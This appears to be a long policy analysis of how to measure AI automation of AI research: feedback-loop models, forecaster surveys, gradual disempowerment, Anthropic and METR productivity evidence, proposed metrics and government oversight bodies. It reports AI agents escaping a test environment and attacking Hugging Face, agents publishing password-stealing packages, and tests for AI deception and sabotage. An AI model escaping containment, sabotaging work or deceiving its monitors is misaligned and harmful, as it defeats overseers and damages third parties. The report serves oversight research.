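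The data leave both cases open. Chan and colleagues conclude that fixed compute would rule out a software-only explosion if useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs. Nobody outside the companies knows whether they have to. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute, which suggests that small experiments are sometimes enough. But the transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains at high compute and only small ones at low compute, so a laboratory that ran only small experiments might have passed it over.

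Forethought also argues that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips could run more experiments. This helps with experiments of a fixed size. But better algorithms also let developers train stronger models on the same chips, and if an experiment has to use as much compute as a frontier model, the chips can run no more experiments than before.

Limits on compute are the strongest reason to doubt that better software alone could cause a runaway. They are a weaker reason to doubt a runaway altogether, because the supply of chips is already growing quickly.

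### The last few tasks

Even if machines became extremely good at most research tasks, the remaining tasks could also limit the speed of research. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, calculates this limit for a laboratory with a fixed budget. In his main example, a third of the budget is spent on machines, and the overall speed of research is a harmonic mean of the speeds of its tasks, so slow tasks dominate. If the machines became infinitely good at their present tasks, progress would be only 2.25 times as fast. Those tasks would stop taking time, which would speed up research by a factor of 1.5, and the money spent on them could go to the other tasks, which would multiply the speed by 1.5 again.

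The cap rises steeply as machines take over the tasks that people do now:

| Share of human research tasks taken over | Greatest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| None | 2.25 times |
| 25% | 4 times |
| 50% | 9 times |
| 90% | 225 times |
| 99% | 22,500 times |

Going from 90 to 99 percent raises the cap a hundredfold, while going from 0 to 50 percent only quadruples it. A monitor should therefore care most about the tasks that machines still can't do, even when few remain.

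Jones supports the harmonic mean with a study of hundreds of scientific fields, which found bottlenecks of about that strength in the typical field. However, that study looked at differences between human collaborators, and machines may not fit the same pattern. He also points out that a computer can take a minute to invert a matrix that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet his own field, economics, hasn't sped up to match. He makes an exception for pure mathematics and software design, where thinking is nearly all of the work. AI research lies in between, since much of it is software but it also needs large experiments.

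A cap that keeps rising may not stop a runaway. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) finds that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough. In one simulation, automating all software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors leads to explosive growth within six years. Tadepalli's evidence supports the same conclusion. He estimates that each doubling of METR's time horizon lets machines take over about 60 percent of the AI research work that only people could do before. But he assumes that the longest research tasks follow the pattern seen in METR's 96 timed tasks, few of which are long.

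### Harder ideas and slow training runs

The value of *r* already reflects the rising difficulty of finding new ideas, which people often cite as a separate objection. New ideas in computer hardware have been getting harder to find for decades, yet Davidson estimates that each doubling of cumulative research there produced about seven doublings in computing power per dollar. That figure may be too high. The important comparison is between how fast ideas get harder to find and how fast the workforce grows.

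Time is a harder obstacle to overcome. With *r* fixed above one, the model predicts that software will become infinitely good at a finite date, which few if any researchers in the field expect. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) attributes the infinity to treating feedback as continuous. Real feedback comes in rounds, because a new model has to finish training before it can help build the next one. Training runs at the frontier can take three months or more. If rounds have a minimum length, only a limited number fit before any given date, so software can't become infinitely good by then, however much each round adds.

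Ord's result rules out the most extreme outcome but still allows a dangerous one, in which each round adds proportionally more than the last and growth is faster than exponential. Ord considers this the default form of an explosion. Eth and Davidson expect developers to shorten their training runs if progress is fast, because a model that takes three months to train would be out of date by the time it was finished.

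### What forecasters expected

In 2025 METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten "superforecasters" (people with outstanding records at predicting events of all kinds) whether AI progress would speed up at least threefold. A speed-up of that size meant that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

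| Assumption | Experts (median) | Superforecasters (median) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI does better than people at open-ended, month-long research projects | 20.5% | 18% |

The superforecasters more than doubled their estimate when told to assume that AI could do the month-long projects. The experts hardly changed theirs, perhaps because they expected such systems anyway. When asked to assume instead that an expert panel agreed AI could replace human researchers, the experts thought a threefold speed-up was more likely than not, but some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

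The groups disagreed more about the consequences. For each of four extreme events, such as a disaster on the scale of COVID or global energy use doubling in a year, the superforecasters' median probability was below 0.5 percent and the experts' was above 18 percent. The gap remained under the assumption of a threefold speed-up. The sample was small, at eighteen people, and their answers to several questions differed by factors of thousands or more.

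Davidson and Houlden give a probability of about 60 percent that more than three years of progress would fit into one, and 20 percent that more than ten years would. These figures look much higher than the survey's 20 percent, but Davidson and Houlden assume that AI has already automated all AI research, whereas the survey's figure also had to cover the chance that this wouldn't happen in time. That chance has shrunk since the survey. Chan and colleagues, who include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, extrapolate from recent trends that AI will complete months-long research projects by mid-2028, before the survey's deadline.

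### Losing influence without a runaway

Even if *r* is below one and AI never runs away, people could lose control in the way Thomas Smith described for a single official, who defers to a better adviser until he can no longer judge for himself. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extended this kind of argument to whole societies.

They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they need people. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. This gives people influence that doesn't depend on the law, since workers can strike and soldiers can refuse to fire. If machines do those jobs more cheaply, that need disappears, and votes and legal rights lose its support. Losses of influence in one area then spread to others, for example when firms that no longer depend on workers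 use their wealth to shape the law. This can happen without anyone intending it, because a firm or country that refuses to automate falls behind those that do. Each therefore has a reason to continue even if all would prefer to stop.

Chan and colleagues make the related point that automating key state functions could reduce how many people must cooperate for someone to seize power. Governments that live on oil revenue are a rough precedent, because they depend less on taxpayers and many are unresponsive to their citizens. Norway is an exception, but it had strong democratic institutions before it found oil, which suggests that the order of events matters.

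Soon after the paper appeared, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research doubted that this could happen if developers could make each AI system do what its user intends at little extra cost. People could then ask their own systems how to keep their influence, and use them to defend it. This is a good answer for people who still own property and have a vote that counts, but a weaker one for those who depend on wages. Obedient systems also don't remove the competition between their owners.

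The argument is also hard to test, because Kulveit and colleagues do not specify the share of work or decisions at which people would lose their influence. A starting point for work is how much more people would have to do if they switched the machines off. If the machine-to-human ratio for all work is *R*, they would have to do 1 + *R* times as much as before to keep output the same. That is 10 percent more at a ratio of 0.1, twice as much at parity, and a hundred times as much at 99 to 1.

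Suppose that in an emergency people could work a quarter more and bear losing a fifth of total output. They could then manage without the machines if they had been doing at least 64 percent of the work (1.25 × 0.64 = 0.8), which corresponds to a machine-to-human ratio of about 0.56. If they could bear losing half of output, the limit would be 1.5. The point of no return could therefore be above or below parity, depending on how much hardship people would accept.

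The total also doesn't show which work machines do. If they did only 5 percent of all work but that included running the electricity grid, and no person knew how to run it, switching them off could be impossible. Skills disappear slowly, which leaves some time to reverse course. If 5 percent of the people trained for a job leave each year and nobody replaces them, half are gone after about 14 years. In the early years, a ministry that had handed visa decisions to machines could return them to people by rehiring former staff, but later it would have to train new staff first. Chan and colleagues see the same danger in AI research, where people who stop taking part may lose the expertise they need to notice that something is wrong.

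Counting decisions is even less informative. An agency could let machines make 99 percent of its routine decisions and still return them to people later, if people kept the power to overrule the machines and enough trained staff to use it. But handing machines only the power to change the rules, or only command of the police, could be permanent.

### What a monitor could see beforehand

Tracking doubling times would give a late and imprecise warning of runaway improvement. Epoch estimated that the training efficiency of language models doubled about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95 percent interval from 5 to 14 months. A fall from 12 months to 10.7, the first sign of acceleration when *r* is 1.2, would be too small to detect with that much uncertainty.

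A more direct sign is how much each new model helps people do research. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Tom Cunningham and colleagues very roughly estimate how much help would be enough for progress to keep accelerating without more staff or chips. They estimate that Anthropic would have reached that level if moving from Claude Opus 4.7 to 4.8 had made its research 15 percent more productive. Even a fourfold productivity gain from AI, which they think is very likely an overestimate, would be only 9 percent for each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, below their threshold. Companies could measure the gain from a new model by giving it to some teams earlier than others.

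That estimate dates from July, and models have improved since. METR (2026), two of whose researchers worked on the paper, calls the link between better models and faster algorithmic progress the most uncertain part of the analysis and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Tadepalli would start by measuring efficiency, for which the companies already have much of the data. In his simulations, knowing how fast frontier models are getting more efficient would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about a runaway, compared with 24 percent for knowing everything else.

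The signs of gradual disempowerment are more ordinary, and a government could track them without help from AI companies. It could have staff run a service for a week without AI as a drill, count how many people can still do each essential job, and measure how much of its revenue comes from taxes on human work. If a service failed its drill, it could no longer easily be returned to human control, whatever the ratio of machine to human intelligence in the whole economy.

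No single value of the ratio marks the tipping point, but parity in AI research, a ratio of 1, would be a poor time to start preparing. If machine research effort were growing 25-fold a year, the ratio would rise from 1 to 1.1, the lowest value in the table above, in about two weeks. It would reach 5, the tipping point implied by Davidson and Houlden's estimate, about six months after parity.

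## Measuring how much AI research is done by AI

The share of AI research done by machines is the ratio most directly tied to runaway progress, because the software feedback loop depends on machines doing that research. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, April 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, calls this share the leading indicator most relevant to rapid gains in capability. It suggests that if AI systems substantially automate more than 50 percent of AI research, governments should rethink any plan that assumes slow progress.

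Whether anyone has reached 50 percent depends on what is measured. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay from June 2026, reports that the company's own models write more than 80 percent of its new code. But according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the September technical report on Claude Mythos 5.1, the model isn't close to replacing the company's researchers.

### Four figures that people confuse

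| Figure | Recent value at Anthropic |
|---|---|
| Share of code that AI writes | More than 80 percent (May 2026) |
| Share of research tasks that AI can do | 76 percent success on the most open-ended coding sessions, as judged by Claude (May 2026) |
| Speed-up of individual staff | 4 times, the median guess in a poll of 130 research staff (March 2026) |
| Speed-up of AI progress as a whole | No sustained doubling because of AI (September 2026) |

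All four values could be right at once. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, explains most of the gap between the share of tasks and the speed-up of staff. If AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times faster and the rest stays as it was, then:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a project takes 100 hours and AI makes 80 of them ten times faster. Those 80 hours shrink to 8 and the other 20 stay, so the project takes 28 hours, which is 3.6 times faster. Even if AI did its share instantly, the project would still take 20 hours, a speed-up of only 5. If people had to spend 10 extra hours checking the AI's work, the speed-up would fall from 3.6 to 2.6. Anthropic reports that its models now produce so much code that human review has become a bottleneck.

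Research speeds up less than the staff do, because experiments also need compute. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, uses a rule of thumb from Ryan Greenblatt in which the pace of research is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times compute to the power 0.45. With compute fixed, staff who work 3.6 times faster make research go 2.0 times faster. A company could therefore truthfully report that AI speeds up 80 percent of its work tenfold, even though its research progress has only doubled.

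### Fourteen things to measure

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, March 2026) proposes 14 metrics for assessing how much research AI does, whether this speeds up progress, and whether people can still supervise the work.

| Metric | What to count | Who holds the data | What it would reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research tests | Scores on tasks such as replicating papers or choosing ideas | Developers, outside testers | What AI could take over |
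| Comparison trials | Results of people, AI and mixed teams on the same tasks | Whoever runs the trial | Whether people still add anything |
| Sabotage drills | Share of staged AI sabotage that the company's checks catch | Company | Whether supervision could work |
| Misalignment tests | Deception, cheating and sabotage in test settings | Developers, outside testers | How much supervision models need |
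| Compute efficiency | Yearly fall in the compute needed for a fixed score | Company; outsiders can estimate | The pace of progress |
| Staff surveys | Self-reported speed-up, by task and team | Company | Where AI helps most |
| High-stakes decisions | AI's part in choices such as launching a training run | Company | Who is steering |
| Staff time | Hours spent on coding, experiments and checking AI | Company | How jobs are changing |
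| Defects | Share of AI output with faults, by level of human review | Company | Whether review keeps up |
| Subversion incidents | Real attempts by AI to sabotage work or hide misbehaviour | Company | Whether models need closer supervision |
| Headcount | Number, seniority and performance of researchers | Company; partly public | Whether fewer people do the research |
| Compute use | Split between training, experiments, internal use and customers | Company; outsiders can estimate | Whether AI labour inside the company is growing |
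| Capital share | Compute as a percentage of research spending | Company | Whether machines are replacing staff |
| Permissions | What AI may do with and without human approval | Company | How much autonomy AI has |

Chan and colleagues urge companies and governments to concentrate on neglected metrics, but they list eleven of the fourteen as neglected, all except sabotage drills, misalignment tests and compute efficiency. Their reasons are more useful than the list for setting priorities. Most existing data come from benchmarks, and most of those cover programming, so there is little evidence about how much research AI does inside companies. There is even less about whether AI speeds up safety research as much as other work, or about how many of its mistakes human reviewers miss.

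Headcount, compute use and capital share are obvious measures to start with because companies already record them for payroll, planning and tax. But they are easy to misread on their own. Suppose a company spends $600 million on research compute and $400 million on its researchers, a capital share of 60 percent. If it adds a training run costing another $600 million, the share rises to 75 percent, even though AI has not taken over any of the researchers' work. A breakdown of compute use would show that the extra spending went to training, not to internal use of AI.

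Headcount might even rise as AI does more of the research. People become more valuable while a few tasks still require them, so a company could keep hiring until just before it could do without researchers altogether. Most of the other metrics also lag behind events, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge. The research tests are the main exception, but nobody can say very precisely what a given score implies about work inside a company.

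### What AI can do in the laboratory

The most striking results come from work with a fixed goal. Anthropic gives each new model the code for training a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 sped it up about threefold in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speedup. Anthropic warns that the speedup depends on how much room for improvement the starting code has, so the result doesn't mean real training runs would go 52 times faster.

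Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety: whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had spent about a week on the problem and closed 23 percent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's. The agents closed 97 percent, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of compute. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

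Choosing what to do next is harder to test. Anthropic took 129 moments at which a researcher had taken an unproductive detour, showed models the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the human's choice 64 percent of the time, up from 51 percent for the best model five months earlier. These results don't show better-than-human judgment, because Anthropic had picked moments when the human chose badly. On 127 moments when the human had chosen well, the models' suggestions were preferred only about 20 percent of the time.

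CoBench, an internal Anthropic test, comes closer to daily work. A model gets the company's code, logs and messages as they stood at a past date, and must find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. Anthropic thinks a model that could replace its research staff would score at least 85 percent, and Mythos 5.1 fell short. The test isn't a precise guide, because Claude Opus 5 scored slightly higher than Mythos 5.1 even though staff found Mythos 5.1 somewhat more useful for this sort of work. Anthropic has stopped running its older automated research tests on new models because recent ones beat the best human scores on many of them.

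METR, an outside evaluator, reached a similar conclusion. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't find the upper limit of the model's abilities. It still judged the model unlikely to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the model made poor choices about which measures of success to pursue. In a later evaluation, METR (2026) rated Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Fable 5.1 on easily verified work, but again judged full automation unlikely.

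### How much faster do people work?

A randomised trial is the cleanest way to measure how AI affects the speed of work. Between February and June 2025, METR had 16 experienced open-source programmers list 246 tasks from their own projects, then randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent (METR, 2026), but the programmers believed that AI had made them about 20 percent faster.

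That result is now old, and METR has tried to update it with a second experiment, which began in August 2025 with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. Ten people from the original trial took 18 percent less time with AI, and 47 newcomers took 4 percent less, though both confidence intervals include zero. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and found a 6 percent speed-up overall, and 12 percent on tasks where the programmers had expected AI to help a lot.

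METR considers these numbers unreliable and probably too low. Many programmers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, especially after METR cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, so some of the keenest AI users did not take part. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants kept some tasks out of the study. One admitted avoiding tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand, so the data left out such tenfold gains. Others worked on something else while their agents ran, and then couldn't say how long a task had taken.

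METR is considering shorter and better-paid experiments, among other designs. Any such trial needs people willing to work without AI, and there will be fewer of them as AI becomes more useful. The subjects were also open-source programmers, not AI researchers, so even after a perfect trial of this kind, a monitor would still have to guess about the leading laboratories.

Surveys avoid the problem of recruiting people to work without AI, but they rely on people's estimates of their own productivity, which the 2025 trial showed to be poor. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers early this year. The typical respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but said it made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. Respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, around when the trial, which involved different people, was measuring a slowdown.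 METR's own staff gave the lowest answers of any group, perhaps because they knew about the trial.

Anthropic expects its staff's guess of fourfold is also too high. The programmers in the 2025 trial overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. Dividing the staff's guess by the same factor would give about 2.7, though there is no reason to expect the two groups to be wrong by the same amount.

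Small surveys can also be misreported. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the company had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that Anthropic's argument did not account for how much AI could speed up research before automating all of it.

### What eight times as much code is worth

Anthropic's engineers each added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2024. This figure puts some limits on estimates of how much research they did, though it doesn't mean they did eight times as much.

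Kwa assumes that coding used to take half of a researcher's time and that AI helps with nothing else. In a standard economic formula, research output is then the geometric mean of code and everything else, so eight times the code gives √8, or about 2.8, times the research. Amdahl's law, which applies when people keep doing the same mix of work, would cap the gain at a factor of 2. In practice, people who can get code more easily will use more of it, for example by running experiments they would once have skipped.

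The estimated gain is between 2.7 and 2.9 whether extra code can make up for a little other work or a lot. If it makes up for little, coding would have to be about 23 times faster for researchers to produce eight times as much code, and that speedup would free most of their coding time for other things. If it makes up for a lot, coding would have to be only 5 times faster, but researchers would spend over 80 percent of their time on it.

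The weak point is the assumption that a line of code still accomplishes as much as it used to. In METR's 2025 trial, programmers using AI wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per finished task as they did without it. If Anthropic's code is padded by a factor of 1.8, near the middle of that range, Kwa's estimate falls to between 1.8 and 2.1. With the same padding, models that wrote 80 percent of the lines would be doing about 69 percent of the coding.

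Much of the new code also does things that nobody would have bothered with before. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge thought the work would have taken a person four years, but no company would have spent that much of an engineer's time on it, so the fixes were worth less than four years of work. Epoch AI likewise says that its estimates of the engineering effort behind AI-assisted code are an upper bound on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or built something else.

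Kwa estimates a speed-up of about 2.5 times for Anthropic's researchers, though some colleagues at METR disagree. If people do 2.5 times as much research with AI as they would without it, machines contribute 1.5 units of work for every unit of human work, a machine-to-human ratio of 1.5. Machines and humans contribute equally when the speed-up is 2.

| Evidence | Speed-up of staff | Machine-to-human ratio |
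|---|---|---|
| TFD's reanalysis of METR's trial | 1.06 | 0.06 |
| Kwa, allowing for padded code | 1.8 to 2.1 | 0.8 to 1.1 |
| Kwa's central estimate | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Anthropic's staff poll | 4 | 3 |

Anthropic may therefore have already passed parity in AI research, depending on how wordy Claude's code is. A ratio of 1.5 would also exceed 1.1, the lowest tipping point calculated from the returns parameter *r*. However, that calculation assumes that machines can replace people on any research task, and Anthropic's experience suggests that they can't yet.

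### Has progress itself sped up?

Under Anthropic's safety policy, AI research counts as automated if models could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if progress accelerates dramatically for reasons that probably involve AI. In September the company found that neither condition had been met. On its version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, Mythos 5.1 was on the same trend as other models since Mythos Preview, which had jumped above the older trend. Anthropic interprets that jump as a one-off rather than a lasting change of pace.

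The company is less sure of this than it used to be, because its most concrete tests are saturated, it sees early signs of possible acceleration, and its indicators would be slow to show a recent change. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) is harsher about how the company handled the question for its next model, and discusses it under the heading "We Are Being Gaslit Here".

METR had more access than any other outsider in these disputes, and it could publish its overall conclusions about risk. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. Even researchers at the two organisations, who could see the evidence, were very uncertain how to interpret it.

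Another problem with counting only the acceleration that AI causes is that it leaves out the effect of added compute. Suppose staff became 3.5 times as productive over two years while compute grew eightfold. By Kwa's rule, AI would have doubled the pace of research, just reaching Anthropic's mark. AI and the extra compute together would have raised the pace 5.1-fold. A government that has to keep up with AI needs to know the total increase, whatever its cause.

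### Measures that become targets

A measure can stop working once money or regulation depends on it, an effect known as Goodhart's law. Anthropic says it doesn't reward staff for lines of code. A company that did would get more lines, and agents can write an almost unlimited number of them.

A company that wants to impress investors has reason to report a high share of AI-written code, but Chan and colleagues expect that some companies might understate automation to avoid government intervention. A company could move its figure in either direction by choosing which code to count. Anthropic's leaders have put the share of AI-written code at 90 percent or more by including scripts and experiments, whereas the company's figure of 80 percent covers only code that goes into its main codebase. If the law required human approval for every important action, someone could click "approve" all day,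 as Smith's official does, and only the data on staff time and defects would reveal it.

### Many signals instead of one model

Sarma and colleagues reached a similar conclusion after reviewing forecasts of human-level AI. Their review, which language models drafted under human direction, compared expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on compute. The forecasts had all moved earlier but remained far apart. Markets and compute models gave dates in the 2030s. In the latest large survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that beat people at every task, and 2116 for machines that could take over every job. The choice of forecasting method largely determines the date, and too few of these forecasts can be checked yet to know which method is best.

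They therefore recommend tracking several imperfect signals at once and updating them often, as a trading firm would, rather than in a yearly report. Their examples include time horizons, results on private benchmarks, and researchers' own accounts of how much AI helps them.

Requiring several signals to agree can reduce false alarms without missing more real accelerations. Suppose each of four signals detects a real acceleration 80 percent of the time and gives a false alarm 20 percent of the time. A monitor who acts only when at least three agree detects 82 percent of real accelerations, and the false alarm rate drops to 3 percent. This works only if the signals go wrong independently. Staff surveys, code volume and time spent directing AI would all rise if managers told everyone to use AI more, so together they would be little better than one signal. A better set would combine a staff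 survey with compute records, defect rates and an outside test, because the same mistake is unlikely to affect all four.

Only the laboratories can collect most of this data, and Sarma and colleagues expect each to hesitate to go first, for fear of helping competitors or attracting regulators. Outsiders would then have to infer the level of automation from indirect signs, which the review describes as far less reliable.

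## Obtaining the figures and checking them

Governments could collect the data themselves instead of waiting for a company to go first. Jess Whittlestone, then a researcher at Cambridge, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed this in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), the year before ChatGPT came out. They wanted governments to track AI as they track inflation or road traffic, by finding useful measures and repeating them often enough to notice changes. Their list included how well AI systems perform, how widely people use them, what harm they do, and who controls the talent, data and computing power.

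They thought governments should do the central part of this work in-house. Officials who do the measuring gain skills that other departments can use, and their results are more likely to be relevant to policymakers' questions. Contractors could do the rest, provided the government set the objectives and kept the core data. NIST, the US standards agency, had already done similar work. In 2019 it tested more than a hundred face recognition systems and found that their performance varied significantly between demographic groups.

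Whittlestone and Clark predicted that without such a programme, governments would fall further behind companies in their knowledge of AI and would pass hurried laws when it surprised them. Five years later, many of the best figures still come from companies or from nonprofits such as METR and Epoch AI.

Whittlestone and Clark proposed that governments shouldn't seek more information from a company than an ordinary customer could get. This part of their proposal no longer works. Such information is enough to measure the effects of products on sale, but much of the AI research that AI does takes place inside the companies, sometimes using models that no customer can buy. To track that research, a public body needs the privileged access that Whittlestone and Clark ruled out.

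### What governments have built

Britain set up what is now the AI Security Institute in 2023, without legislation, to test frontier models. Its US counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release, and said it had renegotiated its earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The new agreements also allow tests after release, according to ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*.

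In June President Trump ordered officials to write a framework by 1 August for voluntary reviews of advanced models. They finished on time, but Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that the White House wouldn't comment on whether it would publish the framework. Any company that officials hadn't briefed might have had to decide whether to take part without seeing it.

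The European Union has gone further by letting its AI Office, part of the European Commission, demand documents from developers of frontier models and test the models itself. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers must report serious incidents, but *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, an analysis by the legal think tank LawAI, describes large gaps in that duty.

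The Act's definition of a serious incident covers deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. In July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack caused no physical damage, so on a narrow reading of the definition OpenAI had no duty to report it. The Commission's non-binding guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches to the list. OpenAI reported this attack, but not an incident in May in which its agents flooded a public software registry with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal passwords.

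OpenAI never meant to release the model that was mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack. The AI Act applies to models on the EU market, and lawyers disagree about how far it covers models that a company only uses internally. A released model was also involved in the attack, which brought the incident within the Act. If only internal models had been involved, the AI Office might never have heard of it.

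California's existing law, SB 53, covers internal use. Large developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from that use. But each developer decides which assessments to make, so it can limit what the state learns by examining the risk less carefully.

| Body | What it can do | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Demand documents, test models, support fines | Clear authority over purely internal models |
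| CAISI (US) | Test models before and after release, by agreement | Power to make a company take part |
| AI Security Institute (UK) | Test models, by agreement | Power to make a company take part |
| Cal OES (California) | Receive incident reports and quarterly summaries | Power under SB 53 to order an investigation |

None of these bodies routinely collects the figures needed to calculate the share of AI research done by machines. LawAI recommends that California let Cal OES compel records and testimony and examine the systems involved in an incident. LawAI would also replace the summaries with quarterly risk reports that cover automated AI research. It would apply the duties to all of a developer's models, regardless of size, because small models will soon be able to do what the largest do now.

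### What to collect, and how often

California's SB 27 comes closest to covering the list of figures a monitor needs. Senator Josh Becker introduced the bill on 8 December 2026. Besides limiting AI development, it would require the largest developers to publish "frontier visibility reports". Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) explain in *Analyzing SB 27* that these reports would include the capabilities of a company's frontier models, staff surveys on how much AI speeds up work, and how the company divides its compute. They support the bill and advised one of its co-sponsors. The requirement would apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and spent over $1 billion on frontier research and development in the past year.

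The right frequency depends on how fast each figure can change. If machine research effort grows 25-fold a year, an annual figure could be 25 times too low by the time the next one arrives. A quarterly figure could be 2.2 times too low and a monthly one 1.3 times. The stock of chips changes more slowly, by about a quarter every three months at recent rates, but a company can switch its chips from customers to research in a day. A reasonable schedule might be:

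| Figure | Main source | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Chips owned and rented, by site | Developers, chipmakers, cloud companies | Quarterly |
| Compute used for training, experiments, internal agents and customers | Developers' job records | Monthly |
| Test results on unreleased models | Developers and outside testers | Before staff begin using each model |
| Agents' working hours, permissions and defects | Developers' logs | Monthly |
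| Speed-up from AI | Survey of research staff | Quarterly, and after each major model |

Testing before internal use matters because the best model in a company may be months ahead of the best one on sale. At the past year's pace, a model three months ahead would score four or five points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index and have nearly twice the time horizon measured by METR. CAISI's tests before public release could still come after a model had spent months doing research inside the company.

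Lifland and colleagues point out that SB 27 counts compute in operations and lets each developer choose how to measure them. This is a serious weakness, because the reported shares depend on the method. Suppose a company has equal numbers of old and new chips, and uses the old ones for research and the new ones for customers. If the new chips are twice as fast at ordinary precision, research gets a third of the compute. If the company counts low-precision arithmetic instead, at which the new chips are eight times as fast, research's share falls to a ninth, even though it still uses half the chips. The law should set one method for all developers, perhaps based on a standard chip like the one Epoch uses in its index.

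Independent verification of the reports would begin only on 1 October 2028, 18 months after the bill's first limits took effect, and the regulator would have no power to audit the reports before then. Over those 18 months, machine research effort would grow 11-fold if it grew 5-fold a year, and 125-fold if it grew 25-fold a year. Lifland and colleagues' median dates for a superhuman AI researcher are all in 2027, so by their forecasts the checks would start after the event the reports are meant to help people anticipate.

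### Company reports and outside reviews

An unaudited report can reach the right conclusion for bad reasons. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low, based on its own tests of the model and other public evidence. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in the report. A regulator with only company reports can't check their conclusions in this way.

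Outside reviewers can see more if companies let them. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, four competitors (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) voluntarily gave METR comparable access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. They also shared non-public information about how staff used and monitored AI.

METR's later work on Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) is a good test of how much such reviews can achieve. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the company's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims their developers didn't intend. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report, so Anthropic had selected all the evidence. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted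 the review but did neither, though METR made minor changes after Anthropic's feedback.

Jurkovic and colleagues thought the risk was probably low as of July, mainly because the models weren't capable enough, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. If so, that reassurance won't extend to more capable models. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even this limited access was valuable, since readers of the public report would have trusted the monitoring too much.

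METR had much more access for its next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. METR agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A government would want to know about this kind of disagreement, and METR could reach its finding because it had seen extensive private data.

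Anthropic had heavily redacted the accompanying assessment of how much AI was speeding up its research. METR was free to disclose the redaction and listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, although some items were hard to describe without revealing confidential information. The October reviewers had seen little, though they could publish everything they wrote. In November the reviewers saw a great deal but couldn't show most of the evidence that mattered. A public body with a legal right to the unredacted version would avoid this trade-off between access and publication, at least for its own decisions.

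### Evaluators inside the companies

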